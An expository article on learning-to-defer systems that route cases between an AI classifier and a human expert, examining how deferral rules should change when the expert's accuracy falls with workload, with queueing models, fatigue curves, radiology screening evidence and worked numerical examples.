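# Deferral and routing algorithms when human error depends on workload

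## Deferral to a human expert and the assumption of constant accuracy

A deferral system divides a stream of cases between an AI model, which decides some alone, and a human expert, who makes the final decision on the rest. Online platforms moderate content this way, with software filtering the posts that are easy to classify and human moderators screening the others. *Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that trains such systems. It fits a classifier, which makes the predictions, together with a *rejector*, which decides whether to hand each case to the expert.

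A Spanish trial of breast cancer screening, summarised in the Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), compared two strategies for reading the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the first, the usual one, two radiologists read every exam. In the second, software sorted the exams, and those it classed as low risk counted as normal with no human reading. Two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read about one-third of the exams under the second strategy and that their workload fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. The recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, also rose, by 14.8%, and the strategy missed the trial's noninferiority standard on that measure.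 Because radiologists also had AI support on the exams they read, comparing the two strategies cannot separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of that support.

A system's *coverage* is the share of cases that the AI settles alone, which was about two-thirds in the Spanish trial. The deferral rate is one minus coverage.

### The standard loss and its optimal rule

Classifiers that may decline to answer date back to C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s. In this approach, called rejection learning, declining incurs a constant penalty c, so the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. This rule does not depend on who takes over the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the constant with the loss of the downstream decision-maker and called the resulting approach learning to defer. Their motivating example is a model that detects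 melanoma poorly when the tumour lacks pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor, but the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse at them. They also proved that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every example.

The usual form of the objective needs a little notation. Let x be the case (a mammogram, say), y its true label, h(x) the classifier's prediction and m the expert's. The rejector's output r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The loss is then

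L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

where 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E averages over cases. In words, the system pays for the AI's error on the cases it keeps and for the expert's error on the cases it defers.

To find the best rule, hold x fixed. If the system keeps the case, the best it can do is name the most probable label, and it errs with probability 1 − max P(y = k | x), with the maximum running over the labels k. If it defers, it errs with probability 1 − P(m = y | x). The smaller of the two wins, so the system should defer exactly when

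P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x)

that is, when the expert's chance of being right on x is at least the AI's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved this for any number of classes. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being right on one image and the radiologist 94%: the system defers. On a murkier image the figures might be 70% and 60%, and the system keeps it, although the AI is much less sure of itself there. The expert may also draw on information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history, and the probability P(m = y | x) averages over it.

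The same logic holds in two extensions. When consulting the expert carries a penalty c(x), Mozannar and Sontag add it to the expert's loss, so the system defers only if the expert's probability of being right exceeds the AI's by at least c(x). When there are several experts, the system compares the AI with the expert most likely to be right on x.

### Training the classifier and the rejector together

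Nobody hands the designer these probabilities, so the system has to learn them from past cases for which both the true label and the expert's answer are on record. Minimising the loss above directly is impractical, because a count of errors jumps between 0 and 1 and gives gradient methods nothing to follow. The difficulty runs deeper than gradients. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proved that the problem is computationally hard even for halfspaces, the simple classifiers and rejectors that split cases along a single flat boundary. Practitioners therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth stand-in whose minimum leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more class. A network with K classes gets an extra output for "defer", and a softmax turns all K + 1 outputs into positive shares that sum to one. On each training case the loss is

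−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The first term raises the share of the true label, and the second raises the share of "defer", but only on cases that the expert got right. At the minimum, label k has the share P(y = k | x) / (1 + a) and "defer" has the share a / (1 + a), where a = P(m = y | x). The denominators match, so picking the largest share reproduces the optimal rule. This property is called *consistency*. Mozannar and Sontag proved it for a model free to represent any function, so it isn't guaranteed for a real network with limited data.

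Another approach is to train a classifier, separately train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare their outputs. This is also consistent, but the classifier uses capacity on cases the expert would have handled anyway. Mozannar and Sontag tested this method and the joint one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who always identified five of the classes correctly and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, the joint method reached 70.12% accuracy and the separate one 62.33%.

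*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) brings together many of the defects that later work found in the surrogate. One is that the expert's accuracy is recovered from the network's "defer" share p as p / (1 − p), which exceeds 1 when p exceeds one half, so an imperfectly trained network can return an "accuracy" above 100%. This matters particularly for load, because a designer who wants to weigh one more deferral against the extra human error it causes needs the probabilities themselves, while the standard rule only needs the comparison between expert and AI to be right. With several experts, the surrogate also overweights easy cases: when six of eight experts are right on an example, it counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Montreuil and colleagues separate the classes from the experts, using a softmax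 for the classes and an independent output between 0 and 1 for each expert.

### Where constancy enters

These methods assume that the expert's accuracy, P(m = y | x), depends only on x. Madras and colleagues call the decision-maker a "fixed, unknown black-box", and Mozannar and Sontag assume that every recorded expert answer comes from one distribution, given the case and its true label. The expected number of errors over a day is therefore a sum with one term per case, and the decision on one case does not affect the term for any other. Minimising each term separately minimises the sum, regardless of the order or number of cases. If the expert is the better reader of every image, the rule defers every image, whether there are 10 or 900.

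Researchers make the same assumption when they score these systems. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a simulated annotator drew answers from real crowdworkers' labels and was right about 95% of the time. Their best method reached 96.29% accuracy at 51.67% coverage, while the separately trained baseline reached 95.09% at 79.48% coverage. The better method therefore sent 48% of the images to the human, compared with the baseline's 21%, for a gain of 1.2 percentage points. The simulated annotator was equally accurate under both workloads, but a real one might not be, and a fairly small drop in accuracy would wipe out the gain.

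If radiologists label the training images at their own pace, the system learns how accurate they are when unhurried, then applies that estimate even when they are busy.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, write that all existing learning-to-defer methods assume constant human accuracy, while Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write that most do. "Most" is safer, at least if one counts related work on triage, because Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, had already let human error vary with effort. They wrote it as f(x, k), a function of the case x and the units of human effort k spent on it, under a fixed budget of total effort. They applied this model to photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for damage from diabetes. Doctors alone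 had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm grading every image had 4%. Giving some images to the algorithm and concentrating the doctors on the rest lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images and partly because more doctors could then look at each remaining one. Cases interact in this model, since each image given to the doctors reduces the effort available for the others. But k is the number of doctors who look at an image, and the model doesn't include any decline in a doctor's accuracy over the day.

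The standard rule can still hold when human accuracy varies. Suppose a radiologist reads less accurately at the end of the morning regardless of what the system does, which is called *external drift*. The designer can make the probability depend on the time of day and still decide each case separately. With *load-caused error*, the human makes more mistakes because the system has sent more cases. The tenth deferral of the day then changes the value of the eleventh, so the sum no longer splits into separate decisions. Two older pieces of mathematics deal with this kind of coupling.

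### Queues

When the system defers cases faster than the expert can read them, some have to wait. Queueing theory models this with an arrival rate λ, the average number of cases arriving per hour, and a service rate μ, the average number the expert can finish per hour of work. Their ratio ρ = λ/μ is the *utilization*, the share of time the expert is busy. In the simplest model, the M/M/1 queue, a single server takes cases in order of arrival, and both the gaps between arrivals and the reading times vary at random. Eindhoven University of Technology's *The M/M/1 system* gives ρ < 1 as the condition for a stable queue; otherwise the queue grows without limit.

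Trouble starts well before that point. The average wait before reading begins is ρ / (μ − λ), and the denominator is the expert's spare capacity. For a radiologist who can read 12 exams an hour:

| Deferred exams per hour | Utilization | Average wait | Average number waiting or in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 1 hour 55 minutes | 23 |

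Waits grow sharply near full utilization because a radiologist cannot save idle minutes for later. When several exams arrive close together, the radiologist needs spare capacity to clear the backlog, and with little of it, the next cluster arrives before the last is cleared. Steadier arrivals shorten the wait, which is proportional to a measure of variability in John Kingman's 1961 approximation for more general queues. But the approximation keeps the factor ρ / (1 − ρ), so the wait still grows without bound as utilization ρ approaches 1.

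A deferral system's coverage, the share of cases the AI settles, determines λ, the rate at which cases reach the human. If 36 exams an hour reach the clinic and the AI settles 75% of them, the radiologist receives 9. Lowering coverage to about 69% raises that to 11 and more than triples the wait. The textbook model also assumes that the server works at a constant average speed however long the line is, and it leaves out errors.

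### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process models repeated choices in which each choice affects the next situation the decision-maker faces. At each step, the decision-maker is in a *state*, which holds everything relevant about the present, and takes an *action*, which earns a *reward* and leads, possibly at random, to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. In the deferral model of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the state is the current case and the expert's *cumulative workload* (the number of cases handled since the session began), the action is to use the AI or the human, and the reward is 1 if the final decision is correct. Each deferral adds one to the workload.

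The *value function* V(s) is the total reward that the decision-maker can expect from state s onward. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) | s, a ] }

where a is now the action, R(s, a) its expected immediate reward, s′ the next state, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The best action maximises the reward now plus the value of the situation it leaves behind. If workload has no effect on the expert's accuracy, that later value is the same whether or not the system defers. It cancels, and what remains is the standard rule.

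If workload affects the expert's accuracy, the standard deferral rule can be suboptimal even with only two cases. Suppose an expert is right with probability 0.95 when fresh and 0.80 after reading one case, while the AI is right with probability 0.93 on the first case and 0.70 on the second. The standard rule compares the AI with a fresh expert each time, so it defers both cases and can expect 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75 correct decisions. Leaving the first case to the AI and saving the expert for the second gives 0.93 + 0.95 = 1.88. The numbers are invented, and the drop is steeper than one would expect from a single case, but real sessions raise the same problem over hundreds of cases, which is to find the best deferral rule when the expert's accuracy depends on how much the system has deferred.

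## Describing how human error depends on load

A *fatigue curve* gives the expert's accuracy at each level of load. The designer has to choose how to measure load, and this choice matters more than the shape of the curve because it determines whether a deferral now affects the expert's accuracy later, and for how long.

Zhang and colleagues measure load by cumulative workload, while Mou and colleagues use a case's position in the session, which serves as a measure of elapsed time. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, consider operators such as supervisors of unmanned aircraft and use a form of recent utilization, a number between 0 and 1 that rises towards 1 while the operator works and falls towards 0 at rest. They also mention an older queueing model in which the server first speeds up and then slows down as outstanding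 work accumulates, so the number of cases waiting is a fourth possible measure of load.

| Variable | What one more deferral does to it | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative workload | Adds one for the rest of the session | Who handled each case, when the session began, and any work the expert did outside the system |
| Clock time or position in the shift | Nothing | The time of each decision and the start of the shift |
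| Recent utilization | Raises it while the expert works on the case; the effect fades at rest | When the expert opens and closes each case, and every break |
| Cases waiting | Adds one until the expert catches up | When each case arrives and when the expert starts it, and whether the expert can see the queue |

Cumulative workload includes work done outside the system, which is easy to forget. A radiologist who has read 40 exams for another clinic before logging in starts at 40, not zero.

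Many organisations already hold part of this record. The database of the English breast screening programme, for example, stores the date and time of every decision. In *The time course of cancer detection performance*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues used these times to identify breaks of more than an hour and work out how soon after a break each of over 170,000 readings by seven readers took place. The share of women whom the readers called back was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. However, decision times alone don't show whether a reader was working between decisions. Fifteen minutes between two decisions may be a hard case, which raises utilization, or a coffee break, which lowers it.

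### The two-phase fatigue curve

Zhang and colleagues model an expert who warms up and then tires. Write n for cumulative workload and w(n) for the expert's accuracy. During the warm-up, while n is at most n_peak,

w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) · (n / n_peak)²

and after it

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k · (n − n_mid)])

Accuracy starts at w_start, reaches w_peak after n_peak cases, and then falls towards w_base along a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). The fall is half complete after n_mid cases, and k sets how steep it is. Zhang and colleagues fix n_peak and n_mid as fractions of the session length L, the total number of cases, including those the AI decides.

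In one of their examples the expert starts at 80%, peaks at 90% and bottoms out at 60%, with the peak a tenth of the way through the session, the midpoint of the fall at six tenths, and k = 0.2. For a session of 100 cases, n_peak is 10 and n_mid is 60, which gives:

| Cases the expert has handled | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 + 0.10 × (5/10)² | 82.5% |
| 50 | 0.60 + 0.30 / (1 + e⁻²) | 86.4% |
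| 70 | 0.60 + 0.30 / (1 + e²) | 63.6% |

This expert loses less than 4 points between the 10th case and the 50th, then about 23 points over the next 20 cases. In general, the steep part of the decline lasts roughly 4/k cases. Zhang and colleagues draw k between 0.05 and 0.1 in their benchmark, so the steep part lasts 40 to 80 cases there.

Two details matter when fitting this curve to a real person. First, n_mid is a fraction of L, so the simulated expert tires later in a longer session. After 70 cases in a 200-case session, the expert above is still at 90% accuracy. A real radiologist's fatigue presumably doesn't depend on the length of the list, so it is safer to fit n_peak and n_mid as numbers of cases. Second, the two formulas give different accuracies at n_peak. The gap is negligible in the example, but for one combination of extreme values from the ranges that Zhang and colleagues use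 for images of colon tissue (k = 0.05, n_peak = 10, n_mid = 25, w_peak = 1, w_base = 0.6), accuracy drops from 100% to 87% from one case to the next.

Zhang and colleagues assume the shape of the curve, taking the warm-up from research on skill acquisition and the sigmoid from research on mental workload. They note that performance on simple repetitive tasks often decays exponentially instead. In their simulation, every case tires the expert equally, cases that the AI settles don't tire the expert at all, and no recovery happens before the next session. The expert's chance of error also doesn't depend on the difficulty of the image.

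### External drift or load-caused error

Suppose a radiologist reads 20 exams an hour from 9:00 until noon, and accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 81%. The decline may be due to the time of day, at 3 percentage points per hour, or to the number of exams read, at 0.15 points per exam. Both explanations fit the data perfectly because the radiologist reads at a constant rate.

The two explanations predict different accuracy once an AI takes half of the exams. If the time of day causes the fall (external drift), the radiologist's accuracy will still be 81% by noon. If reading exams causes it (load-caused error), accuracy will be 85.5%, because the radiologist will have read only 30 exams by then. The choice of algorithm depends on which explanation is true, since only load-caused error gives a reason to reserve the expert for later cases. A falling accuracy curve is not enough to tell them apart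 because both explanations predict one.

The data that Mou and colleagues use have this ambiguity. They come from CIFAR-10H, a set of crowdworkers' labels for small photographs. Each annotator labelled 200 images in a row, so the number of images labelled and the time spent working increased together. Mou and colleagues treat the resulting curves as external drift, so in their simulations the expert is equally accurate at step 30 whether the system deferred all the earlier images or none of them. Zhang and colleagues could have plotted the same curves against cumulative workload.

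Comparing day and night work comes closer to separating the two. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covers scans of the abdomen and pelvis that radiology fellows read by day or by night. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*, the fellows made more errors at night although they were working less intensely, which suggests that the hour or lost sleep was responsible rather than load. Within the night, errors rose from about 2.5% of cases earlier in the shift to 3.7% later. That rise could be due to either the later hour or load, since the fellows had also read more scans by then.

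### Measurements on people

Zhang and colleagues check their simulated experts against a fall in radiologists' recall from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. They attribute these figures to Cowley and Gale's *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (1997), but neither percentage appears in its abstract. Cowley and Gale report there that performance decreased after 70 or 80 minutes of reading and that the time of day made no significant difference.

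Their data came from PERFORMS, a British self-assessment scheme that Scott and Gale, in *How much is enough?*, describe as a set of deliberately difficult cases. "Correct recall" in PERFORMS measures sensitivity, the share of women needing further tests whom the reader picks out. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), including Gale, report in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* that about a third of the 120 cases were malignant, and that readers tended to miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms as the session went on. This happens when readers demand more evidence before calling a woman back, and is not a general loss of skill. With a third of the cases malignant, a 12-point fall in sensitivity lowers accuracy by only 4 points, and a 6-point rise in specificity (the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly clears) would offset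 that. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless use the recall figures as the accuracy of an expert who sorts colon tissue into four classes.

Readers in everyday practice have not shown as steep a fall. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts in England who read the mammograms of more than a million women. Cancer detection did not change significantly over the course of 200 readings without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women called back fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

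The English data show no significant change in detection, with an odds ratio of 0.998 for every five further readings and a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. If we compound this over 100 readings and treat odds as rates, because cancer is rare, the interval runs from an 11% fall in detection to a 2% rise. This excludes a decline as steep as the one Zhang and colleagues use, a 15% fall in sensitivity from 78% to 66%, but not a milder one. In Norwegian screening, which the English team also discusses, the number of cancers found did fall by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. A designer working on screening therefore needs separate curves for sensitivity and specificity, since they can move in opposite directions.

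The English results probably differ from laboratory results partly because the English readers chose their own pace and breaks. The English team cites a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined over time mainly when bags came at a high rate. A deferral system that assigns a quota and a deadline removes readers' freedom to set their own pace, so the reassuring English figures may not apply to it.

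Mou and colleagues motivate their method with a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists who read test sets of mammograms at workshops. Specificity was 82.74% in the early morning, 71.70% in the late morning, 81.39% in the mid-afternoon and 73.95% in the late afternoon. A model in which specificity falls steadily with the hour, or with the number of cases read so far, doesn't fit this pattern. Recovery over lunch would fit, but the study compared times of day, not numbers of cases, so it can't show that reading caused the dips. Specificity also fell during both the morning and the afternoon, whereas in the English study it improved as the session went on.

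Large drops in accuracy were rare among the CIFAR-10H annotators. Mou and colleagues compared each annotator's first 100 images with the second 100 and found that 18 of 2,571 people, under 1%, lost more than 10 percentage points. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so carelessness is a less obvious explanation for them. Harder images were not the cause, since other annotators stayed accurate on the same images. Chance isn't the main cause either, because it would produce a drop this large in only one or two people if everyone had a constant accuracy of 95%. Mou and colleagues chose the experts for their simulations from these 18. One expert fell to about 15% accuracy just after the halfway point and then returned to the earlier level, which a curve that only declines with workload cannot reproduce.

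The last measurement is of time rather than error. *The Distributional Impact of Fatigue on Performance* analyses ten years of London Ambulance Service records and measures fatigue by the number of jobs a crew had already done in the shift. Over an average shift, the mean time to respond and bring a patient to hospital rose by 5% and its variance by 39%, mostly because of what crews did at the scene rather than their driving.

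Changes of this kind lengthen queues even if nobody makes more mistakes. The radiologist who can read 12 exams an hour and receives 9 leaves each exam waiting 15 minutes on average. If reading times changed in the same proportions as the paramedics' times and the change lasted, the average wait would rise to about 22 minutes by Kingman's approximation. Most of the increase comes from the 5% slowdown, which alone would raise the wait to between 19 and 20 minutes.

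### Estimating the curve from ordinary records

The obvious method, grouping the expert's past decisions by load and calculating each group's accuracy, can show fatigue where there is none if case difficulty also changes with load. Suppose an expert is right on 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones at any hour. If half of the deferred cases are hard in the morning and four fifths are hard in the busier afternoon, measured accuracy falls from 85% to 79%. The bias can also run the other way. A system that defers more cases on some days usually does so by adding easier ones, which raises the expert's average accuracy as workload grows and can hide real fatigue.

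The difficulty of cases can vary with the order in which people see them. In one experiment that Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues re-analysed, radiologists looked for fractures in 30 easier X-rays and then 30 harder ones, so the re-analysis had to include a term for difficulty. In a hospital, busy hours may bring more accidents, or more patients too ill to hold still for a scan.

Mou and colleagues could check for this because about 51 people had labelled each CIFAR-10H image. In deployment there is usually only one human answer per case. The AI's confidence can then serve as an imperfect measure of difficulty, since cases that are hard for a model aren't always hard for a person.

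Another problem is *selective feedback*, which means that the true answer becomes known only for cases that a human reviewed. If the system stops deferring to a tired expert, it also stops collecting evidence about that expert and, as Mou and colleagues point out, cannot detect when the expert recovers.

Even for reviewed cases, the truth may come late or only in part. When a reader wrongly clears a woman, the error comes to light if she develops symptoms. The English team counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening. The Norwegian researchers left out such missed cancers, so they could count detected cancers but not calculate sensitivity. Some organisations instead use a second reader's opinion as the truth. That helps less if both readers work through a batch in the same order, as was standard in England, because they reach each woman at the same point in their sessions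 and may miss the same thing.

Session length can also bias the results. If people stop when they feel tired, the 150th case in the log comes from someone who felt able to go on. The English team repeated its analysis on sessions of at least a given length, so that the same sessions supplied both the early and the late readings, and call-back rates still fell. This only partly removes the bias, because the experts chose to continue those sessions.

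### Random assignment and arrival surges

Random assignment breaks the link between load and the kind of case. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes the large randomised trial that the English readings came from. For each batch of 30 to 50 women, software randomly chose whether the two readers would both go forwards through the list, both go backwards, or go in opposite directions. The aim was to find more cancers by having the readers tire on different women, but this didn't work. The randomisation also meant that the woman with the first appointment came early in some reading sessions and late in others. Call-back rates fell over the session in both directions, so the order of the appointments could not explain the fall.

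Reversing a list doesn't separate the clock from the count, because a reader at the 40th case has also been at work for the time it takes to read 39. For that, the designer has to vary how much work comes before a given hour. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the system sends a radiologist 20 or 40 exams between 9:00 and 11:00, and the radiologist also reads a few test exams, drawn at random from one pool, at 10:00 and at 11:00. Write A(t, n) for accuracy at time t after n exams. Then

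A(11:00, 40) − A(11:00, 20)

is the effect of load, with the hour held fixed. On a heavy day the radiologist reaches 20 exams at 10:00 and on a light day at 11:00, so

A(11:00, 20) − A(10:00, 20)

is the external drift over that hour, with the count held fixed. The pace differs between the two kinds of day, and a designer who suspects that rest matters would need a further group that reads 40 exams with a break in the middle.

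Such an experiment is practical when errors are common. Distinguishing 85% accuracy from 80%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 900 test exams in each group, or more if one person's readings on the same day resemble each other. Rare events require much larger samples. The English trial needed about 550,000 women in each arm to detect a change from 7.8 to 8.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

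When nobody will agree to random assignment, an analyst can sometimes use a surge in arrivals instead. Suppose a road accident sends a radiologist ten extra scans before 11:00. The analyst leaves out the accident scans and compares the radiologist's accuracy on routine exams read after 11:00 with the same measure on ordinary days. If accuracy is 82% after the surge and 85% otherwise, the estimated drop is 3 percentage points over ten extra cases, or 0.3 points per case. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, and it is valid only if the surge affects accuracy on the routine exams through workload alone. It fails if colleagues postpone the harder routine exams until the next day. A surge usually lengthens the queue as well, so the 0.3 points may include errors from hurrying as well as errors from tiredness.

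## How the best deferral rule changes when more cases mean more human error

If load has no effect on the expert's accuracy, the standard rule is optimal, and it extends easily to a cap on the number of deferrals. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) shows that the best rule under a cap is still a threshold on the difference between the model's loss and the human's. The designer can rank cases by how much deferral reduces the loss, then defer from the top of the list until deferral stops helping or the cap is reached. This works because, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) notes, the benefit of deferring one case does not depend on which others the system defers.

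When human error depends on workload, the decision to defer one case is no longer independent of the others. Deferring an extra case may lower the expert's accuracy on all the deferred cases, or only on those that come after it. The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

### Load shared by all deferred cases

Suppose a radiologist has a fixed morning and divides it evenly among the deferred exams, so that each extra exam leaves less time for all of them. Let d be the share of cases deferred and h(d) the expert's accuracy on every deferred case. Rank the cases from hardest to easiest for the AI, and let a(q) be the AI's accuracy at position q, which runs from 0 to 1. The expert is equally accurate on all deferred cases, so the system should defer the ones that are hardest for the AI. Total accuracy is then

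A(d) = d · h(d) + ∫ a(q) dq, with q running from d to 1

Raising d slightly gives the expert one more case, worth h(d), and takes it from the AI, which loses a(d). It also changes the expert's accuracy on the cases already deferred, by d · h′(d) in total. At the best d between 0 and 1, these effects cancel:

h(d) + d · h′(d) = a(d)

The *myopic rule*, which defers whenever the expert is more likely than the AI to be right at the current workload, stops where h(d) = a(d). It leaves out the term d · h′(d), which is negative when load causes errors. The size of that term is the *marginal cost of deferral*, the accuracy lost on the other deferred cases when one more is added. The expert should take a case only when the expected advantage over the AI is at least this large. Queueing models make a similar correction for delay. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) counts the congestion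 each post would cause when deciding whether to admit it, and *Queue & AI* (2026) applies a penalty for using reviewers' time that rises as the queue fills.

For a worked example, let h(d) = 0.95 − 0.3d and a(q) = 0.5 + 0.5q. The expert starts at 95% and loses 3 points for each extra tenth of the cases, while the AI ranges from a coin toss on the hardest case to certainty on the easiest. Total accuracy works out as

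A(d) = 0.75 + 0.45d − 0.55d²

| Rule | Share deferred | Expert's accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | n/a | 75.0% |
| Best rule | 0.41 | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Myopic rule, using accuracy at the current load | 0.56 | 78.1% | 82.9% |
| Standard rule, assuming a fresh expert | 0.90 | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Expert alone | 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |

A designer who measured the expert at 95% under a light load would defer 90% of cases, expect a total accuracy of 95%, and get 71%, which is worse than using the AI alone. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that deferring a set of cases raises accuracy only if the expert is more accurate on that set than the model. At d = 0.90, the AI would have been right on 72.5% of the deferred cases, while the overloaded expert is right on 68%. In this example, deferral beats the AI alone only if the designer defers less than 82% of cases.

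Suppose the designer notices the problem, measures the expert's accuracy again at the new load and resets the rule. Since the expert is now 68% accurate, the new rule sends the expert only 36% of the cases. At that lighter load, accuracy recovers to 84%, and the next update raises the share to 68%. Further updates give 49%, then 61%, and the share eventually settles at 56%. Retraining on fresh data leads to the same answer as the myopic rule because the designer sees only the expert's average accuracy at the current load, not how it would change with one more case. If the expert's accuracy fell faster with load than the AI's rises with rank, the share would never settle.

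At the best deferral share, 41%, the expert is right on 82.7% of cases and the AI on 70.5% of the next-hardest ones. The AI keeps those cases even though it is about 12 points less accurate. Switching from the myopic rule to the best one gains only 1.3 points here, while measuring the expert under the real load instead of a light one gains 12, so a designer with limited time should get the measurement right first.

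The condition h(d) + d · h′(d) = a(d) can have several solutions if the expert's accuracy drops steeply and then levels off, as in a sigmoid fatigue curve. On the steep part, each extra case sharply lowers the expert's accuracy. Once accuracy reaches its floor, extra cases no longer lower it, and deferring more of them may raise total accuracy again if the AI is weak enough. Calculating total accuracy over the whole range of d is therefore safer than stopping at the first solution.

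### An early version with a fixed budget of doctors

In 2019, Raghu and colleagues optimised a form of shared load in which images share a fixed amount of doctors' attention. Their planner has N images and a budget of cN units of human effort. If the algorithm takes a share α of the images, each of the others gets c/(1 − α) units. For example, with a budget of one doctor's grade per image, leaving three quarters of the images to the algorithm allows four grades for each of the rest.

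For a given α, they score each image by f(x, c/(1 − α)) − g(x), where f is the human error at effort c/(1 − α) and g is the algorithm's error. They send the images with the highest scores to the algorithm, then repeat this for different values of α and compare the results. The score depends on α as h(d) depends on d.

In Raghu and colleagues' retinal data, dividing the images between the doctors and the algorithm gave the lowest error, even though the doctors were more accurate on only about 5% of the images. The researchers trained two small neural networks to predict where the doctors and the algorithm would err. Even a cruder score, based only on the algorithm's uncertainty, beat both full automation and spreading the doctors equally over all images. Ranking images by the true difference in error did much better than using the networks or the cruder score, so much of the possible gain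 depended on better predictions of error.

Raghu and colleagues calculated the effect of the reallocation using grades that real doctors had already given, drawing the required number for each image and taking the majority. Majority voting helps because doctors make partly different mistakes. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time, independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. No doctor in the study read fewer images or spent longer on them as a result of the triage, so the experiment did not measure how much an individual doctor improves under a lighter load.

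### Load that accumulates over a session

With cumulative workload, a deferral affects only the cases that come later. Let w(n) be the expert's accuracy after n cases, as before, and let V(n) be the number of correct decisions the system can expect on all remaining cases if the expert has handled n so far. If the AI's accuracy on the present case is a, deferring is worth w(n) + V(n + 1) and keeping the case is worth a + V(n). The system should defer when

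w(n) − a ≥ V(n) − V(n + 1)

The left side is the expert's present advantage, and the right side is how much one more unit of workload reduces future value. This reduction also depends on how many cases remain. It is zero on the last case of the session, so the myopic rule is correct there.

In another session of two cases, the expert is right with probability 0.95 when fresh and 0.70 after one case, while the AI is right with probability 0.80 on the first case and 0.40 on the second. The expert will take the second case either way, so V(0) = 0.95 and V(1) = 0.70. Deferring the first case gains 0.15 on that case but loses 0.25 on the second. The myopic rule defers both cases, for an expected 0.95 + 0.70 = 1.65 correct decisions. Leaving the first case to the AI and deferring only the second raises this to 0.80 + 0.95 = 1.75.

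If the two cases arrive in the opposite order, the myopic rule does as well as the best rule. It defers the hard case first, then leaves the other to the AI because the AI (0.80) is better than the tired expert (0.70), for a total of 1.75. In general, the best total does not depend on the order in which the cases arrive.

### Why the order of deferrals often doesn't matter

Suppose the expert's accuracy depends only on the number of cases handled so far, not on the case or the hour. If the system defers D cases in a session, the expert's chance of being right is w(0) on the first of them, w(1) on the next, and w(D − 1) on the last, whichever cases they are and whenever they arrive. The expected number of correct human decisions is therefore

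w(0) + w(1) + … + w(D − 1)

This sum depends only on D, so it is the same whether the deferrals are spread out, bunched together or saved for the end.

The session total also includes the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps. For any D, that part is largest when the system defers the D cases on which the AI is least accurate. Going from D to D + 1 deferrals gains w(D) and loses the AI's accuracy on the next-hardest case. If w falls steadily, the designer should stop deferring as soon as the gain is smaller than the loss.

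In the following session of six cases, the expert's accuracy on successive deferrals is 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.65.

| Case, in order of arrival | AI's accuracy | Myopic rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Expert, 0.95 | AI, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | Expert, 0.90 | Expert, 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.85 | AI, 0.85 | AI, 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Expert, 0.80 | Expert, 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.95 | AI, 0.95 | AI, 0.95 |
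| 6 | 0.50 | Expert, 0.65 | Expert, 0.80 |
| Expected correct | 4.50 | 5.10 | 5.35 |

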